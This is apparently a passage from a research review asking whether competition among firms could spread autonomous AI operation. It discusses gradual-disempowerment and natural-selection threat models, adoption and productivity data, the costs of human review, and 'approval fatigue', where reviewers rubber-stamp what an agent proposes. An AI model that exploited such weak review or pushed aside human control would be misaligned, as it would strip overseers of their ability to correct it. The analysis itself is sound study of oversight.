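Harré does not estimate any of these quantities. One of his case studies is a scheduling algorithm that Amazon abandoned after protests because it gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart. Harré calls this selection against bad rules, but the change happened within one firm. It would be selection between firms only if Amazon had lost business to rivals with better rules.

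### When AI replaces human skill

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models a conflict between what helps individuals and what helps their group. People can use AI as a complement, taking its suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, or as a substitute, letting it produce most of the result.

In each generation, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person in their group. Most fall short, but a few do better and become the next generation's models. AI reduces the typical shortfall, α, but also the spread of results, β, and substitution reduces both more than complementary use does. The model draws results from a Gumbel distribution, which describes the best of several attempts. In a group of N people who all use AI in the same way, this gives

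average result, relative to the person copied = 0.577β − α

gain in the group's best skill per generation = (ln N + 0.577)β − α

With 1,000 people, spread counts 13 times as much towards the group's progress as towards the average person's result. The table uses assumed values of α = 4 and β = 1 without AI, and applies reductions from one of Zhong and colleagues' comparisons.

| Use of AI | α | β | Average result, relative to the person copied | Gain in the group's best skill |
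|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 1.00 | −3.4 | 3.5 |
| Complement | 3.2 | 0.95 | −2.7 | 3.9 |
| Substitute | 2.0 | 0.50 | −1.7 | 1.7 |

Using AI as a substitute gives the best average result in any one generation, so people who copy more skilled colleagues tend to adopt it. But a group that relies on substitution improves less than half as fast as a group that uses AI as a complement. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, populations where complementary use spread took 18 generations to overtake those where substitution spread.

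When people can copy anyone's way of using AI, substitution takes over. Zhong and colleagues then divide 1,000 people into three groups. One group starts without AI, one with a few complementary users, and one with a few substitute users. People learn skills only within their own group but sometimes copy an outsider's way of using AI. In one example, complementary use prevails when 85 percent of the encounters in which people can copy a way of using AI are restricted to their own group. Across 100 runs with other settings, it spreads only when that share is above about 90 percent.

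Few firms are likely to be so isolated. Firms hire one another's staff, use the same consultants and buy AI tools from the same suppliers, so substitution could spread before its long-term drawbacks became visible. People also take their skills with them when they change jobs, so firms that rely on substitution would get some of the benefit of other firms' progress. A firm could still protect complementary use by requiring it, since its managers do not have to wait for employees to copy one another.

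Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks strong empirical support and that AI might let people learn faster. In the table, substitute users would keep up if they went through just over twice as many generations in the same time. The model also leaves out AI systems that independently improve on the best human work. If they did so regularly, a group's progress would depend much less on variety among its people.

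## Do firms that hand operations to AI grow faster?

Some researchers expect competition to remove human approval from business decisions, even if individual firms would prefer to keep it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies with strict human oversight will fall behind those that cede control to AI systems, perhaps until they can no longer compete. If so, the growth gap of autonomous AI operation would be positive, large and lasting.

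### The argument, premise by premise

Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supplies and resources. A firm can copy a trained system for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. They add that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise it closely.

Taxes and regulation could give AI an advantage even where it does the work no better. Suppose a claims reviewer costs an insurer $50,000 in wages and $10,000 in payroll taxes, and an AI system does the same checks for $55,000. The insurer saves $5,000 by switching, even though the AI costs more than the reviewer's wages. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an extreme case in which a tax-filing program with an untraceable owner undercuts its rivals because it pays no tax.

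Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes how people might check an AI system's work carefully at first, then stop after months or years in which nothing needed correcting. He bases his argument on three conditions for natural selection: members of a population differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. He cites the Price equation in support.

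His population consists of AI systems, though, and their fitness is how widely people copy or use them. A system could spread to every insurer in a country without any insurer gaining market share. For selection among firms to remove human approval, four things must hold:

1. Firms differ in how much they let AI decide without approval.
2. Letting AI decide raises profit.
3. Higher profit makes a firm grow faster.
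4. Firms keep their way of operating long enough for the extra growth to add up.

Kulveit and colleagues expect managers under competitive pressure to reduce human involvement, and firms that resist to be displaced. Only the displacement is selection, because the managers' decisions change firms from within. Managers may drop human approval merely because they believe that doing so pays, so the practice could spread even if firms that adopted it grew no faster than others.

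Selection requires differences between firms to last, which may favour firms that hand operations to AI, because the change may be hard to reverse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that as firms come to depend on AI, people lose the skills to take back control and switching it off becomes more costly. An insurer can dismiss its reviewers in a month but may need years to rebuild the department.

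Earlier data showed only a weak link from profit to growth. Almost all the evidence on whether AI raises profit or growth comes from studies of adoption, which record whether a firm uses AI but not what it lets AI decide.

### Which firms adopt AI first

The European Investment Bank surveys about 12,000 firms in the EU and 800 in the US each year. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) use the survey results for 2019 to 2024 in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*. Weighted by value added, 45 percent of firms with more than 250 employees used AI or big data analytics, compared with 24 percent of firms with 10 to 49 employees. The share was 52 percent in Sweden, 34 percent in the US and 22 percent in Romania.

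The adopters already looked like better firms. Of the adopters, 71 percent used a formal system to track their performance, compared with 46 percent of other firms. They had also introduced new products or processes more often, and their operating profit averaged 13 percent of assets, compared with 11 percent for other firms. *Mind the Gap* (Deming, Fuchs-Schündeln and Jessen, 2026) also finds that AI adoption in Europe and the US is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage workers to use AI.

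*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenAI staff and contractors, reports a similar pattern among listed American companies. It compares companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, with companies that did not. In 2024 the median adopter had revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, while the median non-adopter had revenue of $210 million and 424 employees. Companies with higher revenue per employee in one year were more likely to be adopters in the next, after allowing for size and industry. Some non-adopters may have used other companies' AI, which would make the comparison less clear.

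Such differences can create a growth gap even if AI has no effect on growth. Suppose half the firms in a market are well run and grow by 6 percent a year, while the other half grow by 3 percent. If half of the well-run firms and a tenth of the others adopt AI, the adopters will grow by 5.5 percent on average and the non-adopters by about 4.1 percent. The gap of 1.4 points would come entirely from which firms adopted AI.

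The bias can also run the other way. Zhang, Esposito and Yang's *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that American law firms with lower revenue per lawyer report using AI more thoroughly. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) suggests that, outside the technology sector, companies with less productive employees may find AI more attractive. In such industries, a simple comparison could hide a real benefit.

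### What adoption does to productivity

*Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (2025) cites an early study by Tania Babina and co-authors (2024), in which firms that invested in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value. The growth came mainly from new products, which a firm can develop without giving up control over its operations.

Aldasoro and colleagues try to separate the effect of AI from the quality of the firms that choose it. For each European firm, they find the five most similar American firms in the same sector and size class. If most of those five use AI, they treat the European firm as an adopter, whether or not it uses AI. They reason that conditions specific to Europe cannot have influenced American firms' choices.

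The table gives their estimates in approximate percentages. Productivity here means sales per employee, so the sum of the effects on productivity and employment approximates the effect on sales.

| Measure of adoption | Other differences allowed for | Productivity | Employment | Implied sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own | Size group, age, country, sector and year | +16.2 | +12.5 | +28.7 |
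| Firm's own | Also assets, profit, debt and investment | +2.8 | +7.9 | +10.7 |
| Predicted from US firms | Size group, age, country, sector and year | +15.6 | +5.3 | +20.9 |
| Predicted from US firms | Also assets, profit, debt and investment | +4.1 | −1.2 | +2.9 |

Most of the raw productivity gap disappears when comparing financially similar firms. Aldasoro and colleagues regard the last row as the causal effect. The productivity estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 0.4 to 8 percent, and the effect on employment is indistinguishable from zero. Medium and large firms gained most, as did firms that also invested in software, data or training.

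Even the 4 percent may partly reflect good management. European firms are matched to American firms partly on whether they innovate and track their performance, so a firm that does both is more likely to count as an adopter. Such a firm may also be more productive for those reasons alone, and the listed controls include neither trait. However, controlling for a firm's assets could remove some of AI's real benefit if AI had already helped the firm expand.

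French data show the same selection problem. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) cites Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli's finding that AI users are more productive mostly because productive firms adopt AI. Firms that developed their own AI were an exception.

Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, follow firms in a small open economy before and after they adopted AI. On average, the productivity gains were small, came late and soon faded. But firms that used AI for marketing, administration or computer security saw larger and more lasting gains, as did those whose technology automated workflows or helped with decisions. The workflow result is the most favourable to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because automating workflows comes closest to handing over operations. However, one such technology,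 robotic process automation, typically follows fixed rules, so a firm can use it without trusting AI to make judgements.

An earlier French study covering 2018 to 2020 found higher sales and employment among AI adopters overall, but slightly negative effects where they used AI for administrative processes, according to *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organizations.

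Nearly all these data predate the AI agents of 2026, so they may understate what AI now does for a firm. Chatterji and colleagues report that the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organizations that already had it at the start. But *AI and jobs* (2025) notes that firms often need to reorganize their work before they get the full benefit of a new technology, so greater use may not raise profits right away.

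### A higher level or faster growth

The gain that Aldasoro and colleagues estimate is a one-time increase, not a lasting difference in growth rates. If adopters start with 10 percent of a market and their sales rise by 2.9 percent relative to everyone else's, their share reaches about 10.3 percent and then stops rising. This resembles the earlier finding that manufacturers grow when their productivity rises but don't keep growing just because it stays high.

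Growth in fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, is a rough measure of a firm's growth. In the same data, it averaged 13 percent a year for both adopters and non-adopters. Adopters tend to be larger and better managed, so this comparison cannot rule out an effect of adoption, but it shows no sign of the large growth gap that the argument depends on.

AI's effect on profit is also unclear. In the estimates based on American firms, adoption raised value added per employee by 3.4 percent and pay per employee by 3.3 percent. If both figures are right, profit grew about as much as value added and hardly changed as a percentage of sales. An adopter would have slightly more profit to reinvest, but only because it was slightly larger.

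Other results are mixed. The S&P 500 companies that adopted AI most deeply did not consistently have higher revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. Deming and colleagues find faster productivity growth in industries that use more AI, but they do not claim that AI caused it. Another French study in the review found that AI use makes a firm's productivity growth more volatile, mainly when the firm buys its AI from others. Greater volatility would widen the spread of growth rates in any one year without helping AI users gain share over time.

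For law firms, the answer can depend on whether growth is measured by revenue or by the amount of work. In 2025 the revenue of the largest American firms rose by 13 percent while their billable hours stayed nearly flat. Demand grew faster at lower-priced firms. The largest firms might therefore be gaining share of revenue while losing share of the work. Zhang and colleagues point out that clients had begun moving work to cheaper firms well before generative AI, so AI may have had little to do with either trend.

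### Using AI without letting it decide

A firm can use AI everywhere and still require a person to approve each decision. The European Investment Bank's questionnaire describes AI as automating tasks and supporting human decisions. Firms can answer that they use AI in parts of the business or that they organize the entire business around it. Aldasoro and colleagues combine these two answers, and neither shows whether anybody approves what the AI does. In the ChatGPT Enterprise data, nearly all the text came from ordinary chat and similar tools, not from agents that carry out tasks.

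*Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's capability (how well it performs) from its autonomy (how much it does without human involvement). The autonomy scales it collects range from a tool under full human control to a system that does everything without oversight. Citing a 2025 source, it states that agents at the top of these scales are not yet in operation.

The best measurements of partial handover to AI come from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its staff intervened 5.4 times per session with its coding agent, Claude Code, in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In the longest sessions across all users, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Experienced users more often let the agent act without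 asking, but they also interrupted it more.

Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, firms could remove approvals quickly, without waiting for better AI. But the figures come from the company that sells the agent, and fewer interventions could also mean that users had become less attentive.

A firm can use AI heavily without giving it much autonomy, as Google has done. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI wrote 25 percent of the company's new code in October 2024 and 75 percent by 2026, but that human developers reviewed it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was moving to "agentic workflows", in which AI systems work with increasing autonomy. A survey of adoption would count Google as a user both before and after that change.

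Even a record of approvals can mislead. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve an agent's proposals as a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the firm's policy states. It recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. A firm can also plant wrong proposals, block them from taking effect, and see whether reviewers notice.

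Approvals given without real review would also distort the measured growth gap between autonomous and supervised firms. Suppose that autonomous firms outgrow carefully supervised ones by 4 percentage points a year. If half of the firms that report human approval rubber-stamp decisions, and grow as fast as the autonomous firms, the measured gap will be only 2 points.

### When approval pays for itself

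Approval costs wages and time, but it can prevent losses. For an insurer, the value of reviewing a claim is roughly

error rate × fraction of errors caught × loss to the insurer per error

If the AI system makes a mistake on one claim in 100, reviewers catch 60 percent of the mistakes, and each uncaught mistake costs the insurer $3,000, then review saves an average of $18 per claim. If review costs $12 per claim, the insurer gains by keeping it. If the AI's error rate halved, review would save only $9 per claim, and the insurer would do better without it.

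Poor reviewing can have the same effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people asked to approve one step after another stop paying attention. Long use of automation also weakens the skills a reviewer needs. If the reviewers in the example caught only 30 percent of mistakes, review would again be worth $9. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue and designing agents that give people time to think. These measures raise the cost of approval, but approval may not be worth paying for without them.

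Rare, severe mistakes are harder to weigh. An error that costs $10 million and occurs once in a million claims adds $6 per claim to the value of the same review. An insurer that handles 100,000 claims a year would expect such an error about once a decade. If it dropped review, its profits would probably look better for several years.

If customers bore half the cost of each $3,000 mistake, review would be worth $9 to the insurer, although it would still prevent $18 of harm. Liability rules that make the insurer bear the full loss can therefore make oversight profitable. Kulveit and colleagues worry that regulation will not keep pace with AI, which would leave customers with more of the cost.

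The law can also require oversight directly. Mitchell and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, which makes effective human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems, including the ability to intervene and override their output. If such a rule binds every competitor, no firm can gain market share by openly dropping human approval. Firms could still compete by rushing their reviews, which regulators would find harder to detect than a missing reviewer.

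Customers can insist on oversight too. In the legal-services model of Zhang and colleagues, a client allows its lawyers to use AI on a case when

expected benefit ≥ ρ × value at stake

where ρ (rho) is the fraction of that value the client expects to lose through AI's errors or leaks. If AI saves $3,000 and ρ is 0.5 percent, the client permits AI on cases worth up to $600,000. If AI becomes twice as reliable, the limit rises to $1.2 million. Clients' caution thus protects human work most where the stakes are highest, and recedes as AI improves.

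Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 test of AI agents on complicated legal tasks, in which the best model fully completed only about a quarter. A law firm that sent out the model's work unchecked would soon lose clients, but the same model could save time for a lawyer who corrects its mistakes. A firm can therefore profit from using AI while still requiring human approval.

Fagan gives a more general reason to keep people in charge. Companies give managers discretion because nobody can foresee every change in circumstances. A buyer under orders to get the lowest price might choose a supplier that is about to have a strike. According to Fagan, no corporation today eliminates managers' discretion, but full automation may become efficient in some areas. An automated newsletter could collect articles, send them to subscribers and take payments indefinitely with nobody in charge. Insurance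 claims probably fall between purchasing and newsletters, since most claims are routine but some may involve a new kind of fraud.

### Measuring the missing growth gap

No study has measured the difference in growth between firms that let AI run operations autonomously and firms that don't. Estimates of the effect of AI adoption can't substitute for this measurement, because they combine firms that let AI act alone with firms that check everything it does. The difference could be positive for routine claims and negative for complicated ones, and the adoption data would not show either.

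A direct measurement would require yearly records of each firm's sales and of the fraction of its decisions that AI carries out without effective human approval. Even then, it would be hard to distinguish luck from a real difference in growth between firms that hand operations to AI and firms that don't. If yearly growth rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, as among French manufacturers, a one-year study would need about 700 firms of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference, and about 6,300 of each for a 1-point difference.

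Better firms may drop human approval first, or struggling firms may drop it to save money, and a large sample would not solve either problem. It could help if some American states allowed insurers to settle claims without human approval several years before others did. Researchers could then compare the growth of similar insurers in the two groups of states, much as they used staggered banking reforms to study trust. They would have to follow the insurers long enough to include the rare, expensive mistakes that approval is meant to prevent.

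## How fast selection alone could spread autonomous AI operation

Any estimate of how fast selection could spread autonomous AI operation has to assume a growth gap, because none has been measured. The times below illustrate what certain assumptions imply and are not forecasts.

### Starting from a profit advantage

Suppose that autonomous firms begin with 1 percent of a market. They earn 20 percent a year on their capital, while other firms earn 10 percent. In both groups, each point of return brings half a point of growth, so k is 0.5. A dollar of capital supports a dollar of yearly sales, which makes a firm's return on capital equal to its profit margin. The advantage never fades, luck averages out, and no firm enters, closes or changes its practice. Then

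g = 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.05

For autonomous firms to grow from 1 percent to half the market, the log odds of their share must rise by 4.6, which takes 92 years. After the first ten years, they would hold only 1.6 percent. The table shows how long the same growth takes for other advantages and values of k.

| Advantage in yearly return | k = 0.3 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
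| 2 points | 766 | 460 | 230 | 115 |
| 5 points | 306 | 184 | 92 | 46 |
| 10 points | 153 | 92 | 46 | 23 |
| 20 points | 77 | 46 | 23 | 11 |
| 40 points | 38 | 23 | 11 | 6 |

The rough estimates of k for Italian and French manufacturers were 0.3 to 0.45, so the left side of the table fits the evidence better. A lasting advantage of 10 points would also be unusually large. On the curve Mundt and colleagues fitted to long-lived American companies, only about 9 percent of profit rates are more than 10 points above the median.

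Dropping approval cannot save a firm more than approval costs. If an insurer spends 2 percent of its sales on reviewing claims, it can save at most 2 points, and with that advantage selection would take 460 years at a k of 0.5. A larger advantage would have to come from elsewhere, such as quicker settlements that attract customers or AI systems that replace whole departments.

To reach half the market in ten years, autonomous firms would need a growth gap of 0.46, meaning their sales would have to grow by 58 percent a year relative to everyone else's. With k at 0.5, that requires a return advantage of 92 percentage points. Reaching half the market in five years requires a gap of 0.92 and an advantage of 184 points. Some young firms grow that fast for a few years, but autonomous firms as a group would have to keep it up until they held half the market.

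### How common is the practice already?

The 1 percent starting share is also an assumption, and surveys disagree widely about the true figure. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026), 80 percent of the responding firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2 percent gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than 10 percent expected agents to execute trades within the next year. About 100 firms answered the whole questionnaire.

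Other surveys give much higher figures. The consultancy EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41 percent said their organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions. CIO Dive, a trade publication, cites a Cloud Security Alliance report in which 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and 93 percent of those firms, or 58 percent of the total, gave the agents autonomy.

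If we treat these fractions of firms as market shares, a growth gap of 0.05 would take autonomous firms from 2 percent to half the market in 78 years, and from 41 percent to half in only 7. In the third survey, they already have more than half. The results differ so much mainly because the surveys measure different things. For example, an agent that reorders stationery has some autonomy, but few people would call it highly autonomous.

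The lower figures fit better with what firms in other industries allow. In PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm, 90 percent of retailers and 85 percent of construction firms limited their agents to looking things up. An earlier Bank of England survey also found 2 percent, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, but that was the share of AI uses with fully autonomous decision-making, not of firms, so the two results are not evidence that autonomy has stayed the same.

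If the 41 percent figure were right, existing organizations would have to have adopted the practice themselves, because selection alone is too slow to explain it. With a growth gap of 0.05 per year, autonomous firms would have needed 85 years to go from 1 percent to 41 percent.

### Starting from the spread of growth rates

The minimum-time formula requires only the standard deviation of firms' growth rates, so it can be used without guessing the profit advantage. Dosi and colleagues report that, among manufacturers between 2000 and 2007, this standard deviation within industries averaged about 20 points in France and 40 in the UK, with Germany and the US in between.

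The table shows the shortest time in which selection could take a practice from 1 to 50 percent of the market if all the variation in growth favoured the practice, if only the part linked to productivity did, or if only the part linked to lasting productivity levels did. In the second case, the French standard deviation falls to 0.20 × √0.19 = 0.087, because productivity explains 19 percent of the variance in growth.

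| Country | Standard deviation of growth | All variation | Part linked to productivity | Part linked to productivity levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 20 points | 7 years | 16 years | over 95 years |
| Germany | 28 points | 5 years | 12 years | 49 years |
| UK | 40 points | 3.4 years | 9 years | 34 years |
| US | 29 points | 5 years | 12 years | 27 years |

Even the figures of 16 and 9 years are much too short to expect, because a lasting rise in productivity mostly brings a single burst of growth. To keep gaining market share at the maximum rate, autonomous firms would have to make new productivity gains every year while their rivals made none. In France, they would also have to outgrow the other firms by 88 percentage points a year when they held 1 percent of the market, and by 17 points when they held half.

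The last column better approximates what selection on a lasting advantage could do. The approximation is rough because Dosi and colleagues round the variance explained by productivity levels to whole percentages, which range from 0% in France to 3% in the US.

The formula also uses a standard deviation that weights firms by market share, but these figures count all firms equally. Large firms grow more steadily than small ones, so the weighted standard deviation is probably smaller and the minimum times longer. The standard deviation of growth rates also varied widely by industry, from 9 points among French petroleum refiners to 81 points among American drug makers. Using all the variation, the minimum is 15 years for the refiners and less than two for the drug makers. The data include no banks, insurers or software companies, where autonomous operation may spread first.

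However, past variation in growth rates does not limit future selection, because the formula depends on the variation while the practice is spreading, and a new practice can create new differences. If autonomous firms outgrew the others by 46 points a year, the gap alone would produce a standard deviation of 5 points when they held 1 percent of the market and 23 points when they held half. At half the market, adding this to the ordinary variation in France would raise the total standard deviation from 20 points to about 30. So the French and British figures cannot rule out a takeover in ten years, but it would be easy to see in the growth statistics.

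### What would change the estimate

The 92-year estimate assumes that firms grow from their own profits, that no new firms arrive and that firms don't copy each other. Each row of the table changes one of the original assumptions. The rates for outside capital, the capital saved by software and the cost of regulation are invented.

| Change | Years from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| Outside investors add 20 points a year to autonomous firms' growth | 18 |
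| New firms take 2.5% of the market each year, and all are autonomous | 18 |
| New firms take 2.5% of the market each year, and a fifth are autonomous | 70 |
| Autonomous firms need only a quarter as much capital per dollar of sales | 13 |
| Existing firms copy, which raises the log odds by a further 0.59 a year | 7 |
| Regulation costs autonomous firms 8 points of return | 460 |

Outside investors can fund a firm's growth before it earns anything, so selection can proceed without profits. But if the industry starts with $100 billion of capital and other firms grow by 5 percent a year, outsiders would have to put about $165 billion into autonomous firms over the 18 years, two-thirds of all the capital those firms would add. Investors would also choose firms by expected profit, and could spread an unprofitable practice for as long as they were willing to cover the losses.

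A new firm built around AI doesn't have to close an approval department or change old habits. The entry rate of 2.5 percent a year is close to that of new American manufacturing plants between 1987 and 1992. But the result depends heavily on how many entrants are autonomous. If only a fifth are, the rest keep replenishing the group of firms that require human approval, and the autonomous share never rises above about 65 percent.

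**Growth with less hiring.** A firm that runs on software can serve more customers by buying computing power, with less need to recruit and train people. If it needs 25 cents of capital for each dollar of sales, k rises from 0.5 to 2. Autonomous firms would then reach half the market in 31 years, even with profit margins no higher than other firms'. Other requirements besides capital also limit growth. An insurer, for example, needs reserves to pay claims, a licence and people willing to buy its policies.

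The difference in k could also favour supervision. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) links better monitoring of agents with both savings and reinvestment in growth. However, a firm can have the controls EY covers, which are monitoring, detection and recovery, without approving each decision, and good management could explain the whole pattern. If k were 0.4 for autonomous firms and 0.6 for supervised ones, with returns of 20 and 10 percent respectively, the growth gap would shrink to 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2 percentage points, and the takeover would last 230 years.

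**Copying.** The rate of 0.59 comes from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Among organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, an increase of 0.59 in the log odds. Among smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 percent, so the rate was zero.

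American data on AI use of any kind also show that adoption can rise quickly and then slow. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, a rise in log odds of at least 0.52. A Federal Reserve note (2026) found that firms' plans for the first half of 2025 proved accurate and that over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026. But the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026.

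An imitation rate for agents may greatly overstate how fast autonomous operation spreads, because many firms use AI without letting it make decisions. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that 66 percent of American firms with AI used it only to help people with their tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71 percent had replaced only a few.

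Firms can also reverse course, so the imitation rate can be negative. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75 percent allowed some changes to live software without human review or planned to within a year. In August the figure was 56 percent. Such a large fall in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered the survey.

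Even a rule that doesn't require approval might raise the cost of autonomous operation. According to CIO Dive, the FCA plans to adapt its framework to better supervise financial systems that use AI. Regulators would have less time to act if firms copied their autonomous competitors. Autonomous firms would hold 1.3 percent of the market after five years in the base case, but 20 percent with copying.

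Copying therefore matters more than any plausible profit advantage. If autonomous operation takes over an industry within a decade, it will probably be mostly because existing firms changed their practices, perhaps with help from well-funded entrants.

### Lo and Zhao's lower bound

A result about AI systems leads to the same 92, this time counted in generations. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, consider two types of AI system that multiply at different average rates. If the faster type starts at z_0 times the size of the slower one, the expected number of generations before it catches up is at least

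ln(1/z_0) / (difference in growth rates)

For a type that begins with 1 percent of the population, z_0 is 1/99. With a difference of 0.05 per generation, the bound is ln 99 / 0.05, or about 92 generations. The S-curve gives the same number because it is the same calculation without random variation. Random variation makes the expected time a little longer, because the faster type usually ends up slightly ahead of its rival in the generation when it catches up.

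The actual time can vary widely. Suppose a single autonomous firm starts with 1 percent of a market and its growth relative to the rest has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points a year. The expected time is still about 92 years, but its standard deviation is about 38 years. With many autonomous firms whose growth varies independently, these fluctuations would largely cancel out.

They would not cancel if the same failure hit all the firms at once. 凤凰网 reports that outside suppliers provide 53 percent of the AI systems that the surveyed UK financial firms consider most important, and that three suppliers account for 79 percent of the firms' cloud and computing relationships. A faulty update from one supplier could therefore disrupt many firms together.

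Such failures matter because the growth rates in Lo and Zhao's bound are averages of logarithms, which give heavy losses extra weight. Suppose autonomous firms' sales rise by 8 percent relative to other firms' sales in 19 years out of 20, and fall by 80 percent in the other year. The average yearly change is +3.6 percent, but the average change in the logarithm is −0.007, so these firms lose ground in the long run.

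Lo and Zhao define a generation as a cycle of training and deployment, which they estimate takes a few months to a year. If each cycle takes three months and the advantage is 5 points per cycle rather than per year, the 92 generations take 23 years. Adjustment can take much longer than 92 generations when the differences in growth are small. In three simulated cases, the median time for a population to come close to its eventual mix of behaviours ranged from 600 to 2,200 generations.

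Their bound applies to competition between AI systems. These systems can spread without any firm gaining market share, so the bound does not independently confirm the estimate for firms.

In their companion paper on adaptation, Lo and Zhao use the term "seed penalty" for the extra time selection needs when the better type is rare. At a growth gap of 0.05, every tenfold reduction in the starting share adds about 46 years. They prove that this delay has no upper limit under selection alone but is bounded if the other types can learn. As those types improve, the advantage that selection acts on also shrinks. Rival firms could therefore narrow the growth gap by making their own operations more efficient, without dropping human approval.

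### Signs of selection

The following observations would help show whether autonomous operation is spreading by selection or because existing firms adopt it.

| Observation | Under selection | Under adoption by existing firms |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of firms that are autonomous | Changes little until other firms close | Rises as firms switch |
| Share of sales held by the firms that were autonomous at the start | Keeps rising | Need not rise |
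| Who the autonomous firms are years later | Mostly those that began that way | Mostly firms that once required approval |
| Growth of autonomous firms | Stays above the others' for many years | May match the others', or jump once |
| Firms that require approval | Lose share or close without changing | Drop approval and keep their customers |
| Variation in growth rates | Increases if the takeover is fast | Need not change |
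| Organizations that do not compete for sales | Keep human approval | May drop it too |

Most current surveys cannot detect selection because they count firms rather than weighting them by sales. If autonomous insurers doubled their sales while no insurer changed its practice, the fraction of autonomous insurers would stay the same. The rise from 27 to 40 percent among McKinsey's large organizations therefore comes from firms that changed or from differences in who answered. Even if the survey had measured market share, a growth gap of 0.05 would have added only about 1 point in that year.

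Weighting firms by size is necessary to measure selection, but it isn't enough. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. AI users could have outgrown other firms, but it is much more likely that large firms adopted AI more often, since few firms could have grown that much in so short a time. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need data on each firm's size before it adopted AI.

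Researchers should analyze new firms separately, because an industry could become autonomous through entry even if its older firms neither switched nor shrank. They should also record how much outside money each firm received. If autonomous firms grew faster only until that funding stopped, their growth would show selection by investors and would not be evidence that autonomous operation is profitable.

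The last row of the table is based on an idea from laboratory work. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) studies competing AI agents and includes a neutral condition in which agents still vary and pass on their traits, but success does not affect which of them multiply. If a trait spreads even there, selection is not the cause. Public agencies are roughly equivalent because a tax office does not gain taxpayers by processing returns faster. If tax offices dropped human approval as quickly as insurers did, cheaper technology or a shared fashion would explain this better than selection. The comparison is imperfect because tax offices might be copying insurers that had gained market share by dropping approval.
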